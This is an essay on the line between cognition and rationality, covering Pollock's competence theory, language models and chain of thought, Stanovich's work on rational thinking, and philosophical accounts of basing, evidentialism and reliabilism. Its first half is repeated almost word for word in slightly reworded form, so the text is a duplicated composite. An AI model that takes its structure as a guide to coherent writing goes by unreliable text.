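# Cognition and Rationality in Artificial Agents: Limited Resources, Bias, Motivated Reasoning and Well-Grounded Belief

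## What is the difference between cognition and rationality?

Cognition is the processing by which an agent, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program, takes in information, forms beliefs and selects actions. It is still cognition when it goes badly. Rationality is conformity to the norms by which people judge beliefs, reasoning and decisions. A psychologist who records how someone reached a belief is describing cognition, and makes a claim about rationality by adding that the person should have reached a different one.

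The norms of rationality come from different traditions. The article on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces logic, the study of which conclusions follow from which premises, to antiquity. It traces probability theory, which deals with uncertainty, and decision theory, which deals with choices among uncertain outcomes, to the seventeenth century. It places the origin of game theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on what other agents choose, in the early twentieth. The idea that rationality consists in behaving adaptively with limited time, memory and computation is more recent still. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from several of these traditions without settling on one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's (2023) survey of the field, *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no unified definition of a rational agent.

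Cognition can go badly wrong without any failure of rationality. In his draft book *Rational Cognition*, John Pollock gives the example of someone who sees pink elephants. Such a person may be ill, demented or drunk, but seeing the elephants does not make them irrational. Pollock, a philosopher who also built OSCAR, a program designed to reason rationally, counted vision as very high-level cognition, but vision cannot be irrational. A drinker's reasoning about what she sees can be irrational, for example if she knows how much she has drunk and still concludes that elephants have escaped from a zoo. Drink can cause bad reasoning too, and the 1999 essay *Rethinking Rationality: From Bleak Implications to Darwinian Modules* lists the drunk, the exhausted and the enraged among people who sometimes reason in ways that no account of rationality would condone.

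### Why rationality covers reasoning and not vision

Pollock thinks people know how to reason in the same way they know how to ride a bicycle. A cyclist knows to turn the handlebars right when the bicycle leans right, and she does it without consulting a rule. Pollock also thinks much of our knowledge of how to reason is innate. We cannot follow norms of belief as a naval officer follows regulations, by looking up the relevant norm and applying it. To apply a written norm, a reasoner would first need a justified belief that the norm fits the present case, and to get that belief she would have to apply another norm, and so on without end.

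People who have a skill can usually tell when they depart from it. A golfer feels that a swing has gone wrong, and a speaker hears that her sentence was ungrammatical. Pollock uses this monitoring to distinguish rational processes from other cognitive processes. A reasoner can follow her own reasoning, notice a bad step and take it back, but a person who sees something has access only to the result of visual processing, not the steps. He argues that there is no point in saying that norms govern a process we can't monitor, since we may as well say that general principles describe how it works.

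This leads him to a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew for language, between competence (what speakers know how to do) and performance (what they actually do, including leaving sentences unfinished). For Pollock, a theory of rationality is a theory of competence. Philosophers who test a proposed norm against examples and find that it gives the wrong answer are using the same ability to detect errors that speakers use to notice a clumsy sentence. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) retells an episode from the history of decision theory that fits this account, since people could see that a rule was wrong before they had a better one. Early theorists held that a rational person maximises expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. Suppose Alice can toss a fair coin that triples her money on heads and takes all of it on tails. Her expected holding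 after one toss is one and a half times what she began with, so under this rule she should play, and play again every time she wins. If she does, she will eventually lose everything. Daniel Bernoulli's remedy for puzzles of this sort was to replace money with utility, which grows more slowly as wealth grows.

Pollock uses the same distinction to defend human reasoning against experiments in which people make mistakes. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised, people see four cards, each with a colour on one side and a suit on the other. The visible sides show red, black, a spade and a diamond, and people must say which cards to turn over to test whether all the red cards are diamonds. Most choose the red card and the diamond. The right choice is the red card and the spade, because a spade with a red back would refute the hypothesis, while nothing on the back of the diamond could.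 Pollock replies that people see their mistake once someone explains it, so they must already have had the competence.

That seems too generous. A pupil who follows a proof on the blackboard has shown that she can recognise a good step, but not that she can find one. Still, the distinction between competence and performance matters as much for machines as for people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that a system may fail a test because the test is poorly suited to its constraints, and the experimenter may then mistake poor performance for a lack of competence.

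Pollock's own second chapter, *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, raises a more awkward difficulty. It describes "quick and inflexible" modules, built-in mechanisms like the one that lets a person catch a baseball without calculating its path. Pollock adds that such modules probably carry out most everyday inductive and probabilistic inference, and that they too are black boxes. By his criterion, a snap judgement about how likely something is cannot be irrational, yet psychologists cite such judgements more often than anything else as evidence of irrationality. Pollock answers that the reasoner is responsible for what she does with the output. She should use reasoning to monitor the modules and override them when there is cause, so she is at fault if she lets a snap judgement stand when she had reason to check it. His later paper *Irrationality and cognition* (2008) likewise locates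 irrationality in the difficulty people have in overriding what is built in.

### From human to generic rationality

Pollock came to think a competence theory of this sort was too narrow because it describes only human beings. People naturally use modus ponens, which infers Q from "if P then Q" and P, but they have to learn modus tollens, which infers not-P from "if P then Q" and not-Q. In Pollock's example, an artificial agent duplicates a human mind except that it has modus tollens built in. Its reasoning would not fully match human norms, but nobody would call it irrational for that.

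Pollock looks for a wider concept, which he calls generic rationality, by asking how one would build a cognitive agent. The agent would need beliefs that represent its surroundings, likes and dislikes that evaluate the surroundings as represented, and some means of choosing actions that make the world more to its liking. Its actions change the surroundings, its beliefs change in response, and the cycle repeats. One can judge a design by how well it serves its purpose, which might be survival, the spread of genes, or, for a kamikaze robot, the destruction of a target along with itself. An agent in a complicated and unfriendly environment does better with a rich system of representation, long-range planning, and the ability both to reason deductively and to withdraw a conclusion when new information counts against it. Because these features help with nearly all purposes, Pollock thinks they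 supply a fairly neutral standard for judging any agent, human or not.

The belief-forming part helps an agent by producing true beliefs about matters that bear on action. Pollock shows that simpler measures based on true belief fail. An agent could hold every true belief by believing everything, avoid every false one by believing nothing, and achieve a perfect ratio of true to false by believing only statements of the form "P or not P", but none of these agents would get anything done. Sometimes a rough approximation also serves better than the truth. Nobody could cross a lawn by solving equations in quantum mechanics, for example, but a person can do it by believing that people who walk over tricycles tend to fall down.

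This loop does not include introspection. To a builder, self-monitoring looks like a useful component, but in Pollock's account of human rationality, an agent can be judged rational or irrational only if it can monitor itself. The two accounts therefore disagree about an agent that acts on its beliefs but cannot inspect how it formed them.

### An agent that cannot look inside itself

Language models are the artificial agents that raise this question today. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They usually then train it further to answer and act as people prefer. The model writes by predicting one piece of text, adding it to the text so far and predicting the next. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. Because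 each new piece depends on the text so far, the chain can serve as a scratchpad. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training procedure makes better-rewarded actions more likely. Developers use this method to fit language models to people's preferences and to train them to write long chains of thought that end in correct answers.

The first case is a model that goes straight from question to answer, with no intermediate text and no access to its internal numbers. By the monitoring criterion, the whole agent is a black box, as vision is in a person. If the model outputs "All the doors are locked" followed by "The back door is open", then under that criterion no one could call this irrational, which is hard to accept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers a more practical approach. According to its article, whether to credit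 an AI system with reasoning is largely a conceptual matter, but researchers can test whether the system's outputs contradict one another or maximise expected utility.

Pollock argued that nobody can evaluate a process that nobody can monitor. This is nearly right for humans, because the person having a train of thought is best placed to monitor it. But engineers can record internal numbers that an artificial agent cannot access itself, and anyone can check its answers against logic or probability theory, so evaluating the agent does not require it to monitor itself. Without self-monitoring, though, the agent cannot apply a norm to its own reasoning, catch a bad step and go back. Pollock's criterion is therefore better read as a condition for being guided by a norm than for merely conforming to one, as a pocket calculator conforms to the rules of arithmetic without trying to follow them.

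A model that writes a chain of thought can process its earlier steps again and retract one, which looks much more like the monitoring Pollock had in mind. This is not introspection in the usual philosophical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that is not available to anyone else, and contrasts with reading a printout of one's brain activity. Anyone can read a chain of thought, so it is closer to the printout. That may not matter much, since a person who does long division on paper also checks her work by looking at it. But it matters a great deal whether the written steps produced the answer. If the answer came from processing that the text does not show, the model is correcting something other than its reasoning when it checks the text.

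### Believing and acting

Epistemic rationality is rationality in what to believe, and practical rationality is rationality in what to do. Pollock argues that these are not one ability applied to two subjects, though he notes that many people in AI have thought they were. His best argument is that a rational agent suspends judgement when evidence is tied but chooses at random when options are tied. Suppose that Jones tells Ann it is raining, Smith tells her it is not, and she trusts them equally. With nothing else to go on, she should believe neither of them. Buridan's ass, the donkey of a medieval tale, starved midway between two equally good bales of hay because it could not decide which to eat, when it should simply have picked one.

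Ann can settle an action by tossing a coin, but not a belief, even when she has to choose what to do. Suppose she is about to go out and must either take an umbrella or leave it, and the advantages and disadvantages balance. She may toss a coin, but having taken the umbrella, she has no more reason than before to think that it is raining. An agent that settled its beliefs as it settles its actions would become convinced of rain because a coin had landed heads. The same holds if Ann has degrees of belief instead of all-or-nothing ones. Her credence in rain, a number from 0 to 1, stays where the evidence left it. This answers the objection that the two cases differ only because Ann can comfortably have no opinion, while the ass's third option is starvation. I think answering that objection strengthens the argument.

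## What is the difference between cognition and rationality?

Cognition is the processing by which an agent, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program, takes in information, forms beliefs and selects actions. This processing counts as cognition whether it goes well or badly. Rationality is conformity to the norms people use to judge beliefs, reasoning and decisions. A psychologist who records how someone arrived at a belief is describing cognition, and would be making a claim about rationality if they added that the person should have reached a different belief.

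The norms of rationality come from several traditions. The article on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces logic to antiquity, probability theory and decision theory to the seventeenth century, and game theory to the early twentieth. Logic concerns which conclusions follow from which premises. Probability theory deals with uncertainty, decision theory with choices among uncertain outcomes, and game theory with choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. The idea that rationality consists in behaving adaptively with limited resources is more recent still. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from several of these traditions without settling on one. *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), found no unified definition of a rational agent.

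Cognition can go badly wrong without any failure of rationality. In his draft book *Rational Cognition*, John Pollock gives the example of someone who sees pink elephants, who may be ill, demented or drunk but is not thereby irrational. Pollock was a philosopher who also built OSCAR, a program meant to reason as a rational agent would. He counted vision as very high-level cognition, but the charge of irrationality does not apply to it. A drinker's reasoning about what she sees can still be irrational, for example if she knows how much she has drunk and still concludes that elephants have escaped from a zoo. Drink can cause bad reasoning too. The 1999 essay *Rethinking Rationality: From Bleak Implications to Darwinian Modules* lists the drunk, the exhausted and the enraged among people who sometimes reason in ways that no account of rationality would condone.

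### Why rationality covers reasoning and not vision

A cyclist knows to turn the handlebars right when the bicycle leans right, without consulting a rule. Pollock thinks people know how to reason in the same way, and that much of this knowledge is innate. They cannot reason by looking up norms of belief and applying them, as a naval officer does with regulations. To apply a written norm, a reasoner would first need a justified belief that the norm fits the present case, and to get that belief she would have to apply another norm, and so on without end.

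People who have a skill can usually tell when they are departing from it. A golfer feels that a swing has gone wrong, and a speaker hears that her sentence was ungrammatical. For Pollock, this monitoring distinguishes rational processes from other cognition. A reasoner can follow her own reasoning, notice a bad step and take it back, whereas a person who sees something gets the result of the visual process but cannot observe its steps. He argues that there is no point in saying that norms govern such a process, and that one may as well say that general principles describe how it works.

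This leads Pollock to a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew for language, between competence (what speakers know how to do) and performance (what they actually do, including leaving sentences unfinished). For Pollock, a theory of rationality is a theory of competence. When philosophers test a proposed norm against examples and find that it gives the wrong result, they are using the same ability to detect errors that speakers use to notice a clumsy sentence.

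*Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) retells an episode in the history of decision theory that fits this picture well. Early theorists held that a rational person maximises expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. Suppose Alice can toss a fair coin that triples her money on heads and takes all of it on tails. Her expected holding after one toss is one and a half times what she began with, so by that rule she should play, and play again every time she wins. If she does, she will eventually lose everything. People could see that something was wrong with the rule before Daniel Bernoulli addressed puzzles of this sort by replacing money with utility, which grows more slowly as wealth grows.

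Pollock uses the same distinction to defend human rationality against experiments in which people reason badly. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, each card has a colour on one side and a suit on the other, and the visible sides show red, black, a spade and a diamond. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test whether all the red cards are diamonds. Most people choose the red card and the diamond. The right choice is the red card and the spade, because a spade with red on its other side would refute the hypothesis, while nothing on the back of the diamond could. Pollock replies that people see their mistake once someone explains it, so they must already have had the competence.

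That seems too generous. A pupil who follows a proof on the blackboard has shown that she can recognise a good step, but not that she can find one. The distinction still matters as much for machines as for people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that a system may fail a test because the test is poorly suited to its constraints, and the experimenter may then mistake poor performance for a lack of competence.

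A more awkward difficulty comes from Pollock's own second chapter. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* describes "quick and inflexible" modules, built-in mechanisms like the one that lets a person catch a baseball without calculating its path. Pollock adds that such modules probably carry out most everyday inductive and probabilistic inference, and that they too are black boxes. By his criterion, then, a snap judgement about how likely something is can be no more irrational than seeing a pink elephant, although psychologists often cite such judgements as evidence of irrationality. Pollock's answer is that reasoners are responsible for what they do with a module's output. They should use reasoning to monitor the modules and override them when there is cause, and they are at fault if they let a snap judgement stand when they had reason to check it. His later paper *Irrationality and cognition*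 (2008) likewise traces practical irrationality to the difficulty people have in overriding what is built in.

### From human to generic rationality

Pollock considered this sort of competence theory parochial because it describes human beings. People find it natural to use modus ponens, which means inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P. They have to learn modus tollens, which means inferring not-P from "if P then Q" and not-Q. His example is an artificial agent that duplicates a human mind except that it has modus tollens built in. Its reasoning would not match the human norms exactly, but nobody would call it irrational for that.

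Pollock looks for a wider concept, which he calls generic rationality, by asking how one would build a cognitive agent. The agent would need beliefs that represent its surroundings, likes and dislikes that evaluate the surroundings as represented, and a way to choose actions that make the world more to its liking. Its actions would change its surroundings, its beliefs would change in response, and the cycle would repeat. One can then judge a design by how well it serves its purpose. That purpose might be survival or spreading genes, though a kamikaze robot would have neither purpose. In a complicated and unfriendly environment, an agent does better if it has a sophisticated system of representation, plans far ahead, and can both reason deductively and withdraw a conclusion when new information counts against it. Because these features help with so many different purposes, Pollock thinks they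 supply a fairly neutral standard for judging any agent, human or not.

Pollock shows that simple measures based on true belief fail to capture how well the belief-forming part works. An agent could hold every true belief by believing everything, avoid every false one by believing nothing, or achieve a perfect ratio of true to false by believing only statements of the form "P or not P", but it would get nothing done in any of these cases. True beliefs help when they are about matters that bear on action, and sometimes a rough approximation serves better than the truth. For example, nobody could cross a lawn by solving a problem in quantum mechanics, but it is enough to believe that people who walk over tricycles tend to fall down.

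This loop does not include introspection. To a builder, self-monitoring looks like a useful component, but in Pollock's account of human rationality, the question of whether an agent is rational arises only if it can monitor itself. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether that question applies to an agent that acts on its beliefs but cannot inspect how it formed them.

### An agent that cannot look inside itself

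This question arises for language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They usually then train it further to answer and act as people prefer. The model writes by repeatedly predicting one piece of text and adding it to what is already there. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer, and it can serve as a scratchpad because each new piece of text depends on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes better-rewarded actions more likely. Developers use this method to fit language models to people's preferences and to train them to write long chains of thought that end in correct answers.

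The first case is a model that goes straight from question to answer, with no intermediate text and no access to its internal numbers. By the monitoring criterion, the whole agent is a black box, as vision is in a person. If the model said that all the doors are locked and, in the next sentence, that the back door is open, we could not call this irrational under the criterion, which is hard to accept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes a more practical approach. It says that whether to credit an AI system with reasoning is largely a conceptual matter, but that researchers can test whether its outputs contradict one another or maximise expected utility.

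Pollock argued that people cannot evaluate a process they cannot monitor. This is nearly right for human beings, because the person best placed to watch a train of thought is the one having it. But engineers can record numbers inside an artificial agent that the agent itself cannot access, and anyone can check its answers against logic or probability theory, so evaluation does not require self-monitoring. The agent still cannot apply a norm to its own process by catching a bad step and going back. A system's output can also meet a norm that the system is not trying to follow, as a pocket calculator's does with the rules of arithmetic. Pollock's criterion therefore works better as a test of whether an agent follows a norm than of whether its output meets one.

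When a model writes a chain of thought, it can process its earlier steps again and retract one, which looks much more like the monitoring Pollock had in mind. This is not introspection in the usual philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way, available only to oneself, of learning about one's current or very recent mental states, and contrasts it with examining readouts of one's brain activity. Anyone can read a chain of thought, so checking it is closer to examining a readout. That difference may not matter much, since a person who does long division on paper also checks her work by looking at it. But it matters a great deal whether the written steps produced the answer, because if the answer came from processing that the text does not show, a model that checks its text is correcting something other than its reasoning.

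### Believing and acting

Epistemic rationality is rationality in what to believe, and practical rationality is rationality in what to do. Pollock argues against treating these as one ability applied to two subjects, which he notes has been a common view in AI. His best argument is that a rational agent suspends judgement when the evidence is tied but chooses at random when its options are tied. Suppose that Jones tells Ann it is raining, Smith tells her it is not, and she trusts them equally. With nothing else to go on, she should believe neither of them. Buridan's ass, the donkey of a medieval tale, starved midway between two equally good bales of hay because it could not decide which to eat. It should have picked one at random.

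The difference does not lie only in the alternatives on offer, although Ann can comfortably have no opinion and the ass's third option is starvation. Suppose Ann is about to go out and must either take an umbrella or leave it, and the reasons for and against happen to balance. She may toss a coin, but if she then takes the umbrella, she has no more reason than before to think that it is raining. An agent that settled its beliefs as it settles its actions would believe it was raining because a coin had landed heads. The same holds if Ann has degrees of belief instead of all-or-nothing ones. The toss gives her no new evidence about the weather, so her credence in rain, a number from 0 to 1, stays the same.

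Pollock also argues that neither kind of cognition can be reduced to the other. If an agent had to choose its beliefs as it chooses actions, it would need beliefs about its situation to choose well, and it would have to choose those beliefs too, which leads to a regress. Forming beliefs also cannot replace choosing actions, because someone may conclude that she should get up and still be lying in bed. He nonetheless thinks the two are closely connected. Agents form beliefs largely to act on them, and he attributes much of planning to the processes that form beliefs.

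### Norms, descriptions and advice

A normative claim is about how an agent should reason or choose. A descriptive claim is about how agents actually do. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich assigns descriptive work mostly to psychologists, who look for the mechanisms behind the patterns they observe. A prescriptive claim is advice about what an agent with its actual habits and limits could do to come closer to the norm.

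One medical problem can illustrate all of them. In the version that Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, present, a virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. A person picked at random tests positive. How likely is it that she has the virus? The norm here is Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

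0.001 × 1 ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

So the correct answer is about 2 per cent. The descriptive finding is that people most commonly answer 95 per cent. A sensible prescription would be to count people instead of multiplying probabilities. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the others test positive, so about one positive in 51 is genuine. Whether that advice works is again a descriptive question, since Bayes' rule can be the correct norm even if telling people to apply it doesn't help them.

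Pollock's theory doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it derives norms for human beings from a description of what they know how to do. In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) find a similar mix in AI. AI researchers use rationality as a benchmark that machines should meet, but many also want machines to reason like humans, partly because people need to understand and work with the machines, and partly because humans are the only commonly acknowledged rational agents. Since the 1960s, experiments such as Wason's have shown that people often fall short of the norms for human reasoning, so a machine that met those norms perfectly would not reason as people do. Besold and Uckelman expect that such a machine would unsettle its users, as robots do when they look almost but not quite human (the "uncanny valley"), and that it would almost certainly fail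 the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. They conclude that the norm for machines is based on a description of how people reason.

The argument holds for researchers who share the aim, and Besold and Uckelman admit that not all do. They exclude AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner, and the pocket calculator, which people only need to give correct results. They also concede that the evidence for the uncanny valley is inconsistent. The argument is weaker when it moves from saying that a system should be similar enough to us to understand to saying that it should make similar mistakes. A doctor can follow a colleague who gets the virus problem right, and she would hardly prefer one who answers 95 per cent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's survey gives a fuller set of alternatives, in which a designer may aim at reasoning or at behaviour and may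 model either on human beings or on an ideal. Language models, though, can pick up human habits even if nobody adopts those habits as a norm. The same survey explains that systems that learn statistically from human data take on biases from the data, whereas systems that follow hand-written rules take on biases from the rules.

### Rational thinking as a measurable trait

Psychologists have drawn the line between cognition and rationality differently, by asking whether people with strong cognitive abilities also think rationally. In Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind does the fast, automatic processing, much like Pollock's modules. The algorithmic mind supplies computational power, which intelligence tests measure. The reflective mind consists of thinking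 dispositions, which different tests measure. He told Big Think that he uses the word "dysrationalia" for a failure to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence.

A well-known puzzle shows what he means. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, but then the total would be £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. Stanovich and West report that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, though presumably most of them could do the arithmetic.

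Correlations provide more systematic evidence. Stanovich and West reported that performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks correlated with intelligence at roughly .20 to .35. Differences in intelligence therefore statistically account for about 4 to 12 per cent of the differences in performance (the correlations squared). In their university samples, myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's own side, was virtually independent of intelligence. Several classic effects, such as the influence of irrelevant starting numbers on estimates, were also virtually independent of intelligence when each participant saw only one version of the problem.

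Pollock could reply that these are all performance errors. In *Who Is Rational?*, Stanovich considers that reply and three other objections: that the tasks exceed human capacity, that experimenters apply the wrong norm, and that participants misread the question. He thinks that differences between individuals bear on all four. Momentary lapses should be roughly random, so if the same people keep making the same errors, the cause is something more stable than inattention. This is evidence against performance errors in the narrow sense of lapses, but not in Pollock's broader sense, because someone may have a lasting disposition not to use what she knows. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to call the knowledge or the habit of using it "rationality", though the habit matters more for predicting what an agent will do.

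Researchers have not settled how distinct rationality and intelligence are. Testing university students, who vary less in intelligence than the public, weakens the measured correlation between the two, as do unreliable tests. Stanovich and West say that substantial discrepancies remain after correcting for both problems. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) still treated it as an open question whether the two are empirically distinct.

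## When is a belief or a decision well grounded?

People can have good evidence and not use it, just as they can know how to reason well and not do it. Suppose a detective has conclusive evidence that Grey committed a burglary. His fingerprints are on the safe, a camera recorded him leaving, and the stolen jewels are in his attic. She has read and understood the file, but she believes Grey is guilty because he once humiliated her at a party, and she would believe it just as firmly if the file were empty. Her belief is true and her evidence supports it, but she does not hold it for a good reason.

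Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, distinguish two kinds of justification. The detective has propositional justification because she has good enough reasons to believe Grey is guilty, whether or not she believes it. Her belief lacks doxastic justification, which requires holding the belief in the right way, normally for good reasons. A colleague who believes Grey is guilty because of the evidence in the file has both kinds. The two detectives would give the same answer today, but if all that evidence were discredited tomorrow, only the colleague would change his mind.

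### Believing for a reason

The basing relation links a belief to the reasons for which someone actually holds it. Not every cause of a belief is a reason in this sense. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the subject, illustrates this with two examples. Bobby expects to meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie, which is a bad reason but still his reason. Jessie has a brain lesion that has just made some groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains her beliefs, but it is not her reason for holding them.

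On the most common account of basing, which is causal, a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief. This gives the right result for the detective, because only his grudge causes his belief. But one belief can cause another by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* quotes an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets so rattled that he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for that belief.

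Kevin McCain deals with such cases by counting only direct causes, where X causes Y, roughly, if intervening to change X would change Y in a regular way. The pain is a direct cause of the belief about the leg, and the sight of Sylvia is not. A drawback is that if Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, her belief in t is not based on p, although McCain says that it still depends on p. Two other accounts would also exclude the sight of Sylvia. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person thinks the reason supports it. John Turri requires the causal link between them to display a habit of thought, such as reasoning by modus ponens.

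Keith Lehrer devised a case in which a good reason seems to support a belief without causing it. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in the cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then works out a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent of that murder, and he sees that it does. But he so badly wants one man to be guilty of all eight that the argument alone could never have convinced him. Lehrer thinks the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge, so his belief must be based on it. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer holds the belief only because of the cards, it is not knowledge. Bondy and Carter report in *The Superstitious Lawyer’s Inference* that the case has divided epistemologists ever since.

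Marshall Swain sided with Lehrer but tried to keep a link to causation. On his counterfactual account, a belief can also rest on a reason that did not cause it, provided the reason would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing and the person had still held the belief. If the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without the cards, the argument would have been what convinced him. Joseph Tolliver objected with the example of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time one swing takes. If she had held both beliefs without measuring anything, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore implies that she believes the length because of the period, which is backwards. The account also seems to get the detective wrong. The file would have convinced her if she had not held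 the grudge, so by Swain's test her belief already rests on the file.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists a simpler test, under which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief when she loses the reason. The detective correctly fails this test. But so does someone who has two independent reasons, each enough to convince her, because she would keep the belief after losing either one. McCain's definition allows for this by setting redundant causes aside. It also includes the opposite test, of whether the reasons would be enough to sustain the belief if every other direct cause were removed.

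On doxastic accounts, a person's belief rests on a reason if she thinks it is a good reason for that belief. A related account, also on Bondy's list, appeals to what she would say if asked for her reasons. On both accounts, the detective's belief would too easily count as resting on the file, which the detective would cite, perhaps sincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case, in which Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be very odd to conclude that his belief about what he had for breakfast now rests on his belief in God. Small children raise the opposite problem, since they seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of a good reason.

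Keith Korcz combines the two approaches. On his account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it through the person's own thinking. It also rests on the reason if the person thinks the reason is a good one, provided she came to think so because of the reason and the belief themselves and not, for example, because a cult leader told her so. Critics call the combination ad hoc. One reply is that people take account of reasons in both ways, sometimes by responding to them and sometimes by reflecting on them.

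The causal account is the most useful of these for judging an agent, because it separates the reasons that cause the agent's beliefs and decisions from the reasons it gives. In *Pushing the Bounds of Rationality*, Godden argues that when someone's belief and her stated reasons don't change together, this is a sign that those were not her actual reasons. A language model's answer can also fail to depend on the explanation it writes, and experiments can test for this.

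A belief based on good reasons can still be unjustified if one reasons badly from them. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was seen at the scene and left fingerprints on the weapon. Miss Proper concludes from these facts that he is guilty. Miss Improper draws the same conclusion from them, but only because she reads in tea leaves that they make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. In another of Turri's cases, two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. One man applies modus ponens, and the other uses a rule that permits any conclusion from any two premises. Both conclude that the Spurs will win, but only the first is justified in believing it.

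Turri compares someone who has good reasons but forms a belief badly to a carpenter who has the finest tools and timber and still builds a bad deck. He proposes to explain propositional justification (having good reason to believe something) in terms of doxastic justification (believing it in a justified way). On his view, a person has good reason to believe a proposition because she has at least one way of coming to believe it that would make her belief justified. What an agent has good reason to believe therefore depends partly on what it is able to work out.

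### Evidence or reliability

An account of basing does not settle which grounds are good. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that only evidence matters. One can believe a proposition, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and the justified attitude is the one that fits the evidence one has at the time. Someone who looks at a lawn in broad daylight should believe that something green is in front of her, someone who has tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour, and everyone should suspend judgement about whether the number of ducks is even. Philosophers disagree about what "fit" means. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, some think the evidence must entail the belief, some that it must make the belief probable, and some that the belief must be the best explanation of the evidence.

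The standard objection uses a case much like the detective's. Alfred has good reason to believe p, and good reason to believe that if p then q. But he distrusts modus ponens, and believes q because he likes the sound of the sentence. Evidentialism implies that his belief is justified. Feldman and Conee accept this, but also assess whether a belief is well founded. A well-founded belief is justified and based on evidence the person has and that the belief fits, and it must also fit any larger body of her evidence. Alfred's belief is justified but not well founded. The last condition excludes beliefs that fit only a favourable selection of the person's evidence.

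Feldman and Conee's theory covers only the evidence that a person already has. Hilary Kornblith describes a headstrong young physicist so obsessed with his own success that he does not hear a senior colleague's devastating objection to his paper. Feldman and Conee reply that if he did not notice the objection, his belief in his theory is as justified as it was before, although he may lack intellectual integrity. Separating the two judgements is reasonable, but it means that an agent can keep its beliefs justified by never looking for counterevidence, so anyone who designs an agent will also want to judge how it gathers evidence.

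Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, starts instead from how beliefs come about. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs. Goldman therefore proposes that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view called reliabilism. This also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far away, because people make fewer mistakes about things they see up close. Reasoning needs a different standard, since good reasoning from false premises can easily lead to false conclusions. Goldman requires it to be conditionally reliable, which means its conclusions are usually true when its premises are. The beliefs it starts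 from must also be justified.

On this theory, a belief can stay justified after the believer has forgotten why she formed it. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but could not say how they came to believe it. This is awkward for evidentialists, since the original evidence is gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a possible reply, which is that such a person still has some evidence because she feels sure about the tigers and that feeling has proved reliable in the past.

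Laurence BonJour objects to reliabilism with the case of a clairvoyant whose power is reliable but who has no evidence that he has it. The power causes him to believe that the President is in New York. Feldman and Conee think he has no reason to believe this, however often he is right. A reliabilist could say that ordinary sight is no better off, since people simply trust their eyes and their eyes work. Feldman and Conee answer that people, unlike the clairvoyant, have plenty of evidence that their eyes are reliable. What they see agrees with what their other senses tell them, and other people have been telling them since childhood what they are looking at.

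Goldman discusses a related difficulty. If a benevolent demon made wishes come true, wishful thinking would be reliable, but it is hard to accept that it would justify anyone's beliefs. He suggests that perhaps wishful thinking would justify beliefs in that case. Alternatively, he says, one could judge a process's reliability only by its success in environments that nobody manipulates, or judge beliefs in imaginary worlds by whether the process behind them is reliable in ours. He is unsure which reply is best.

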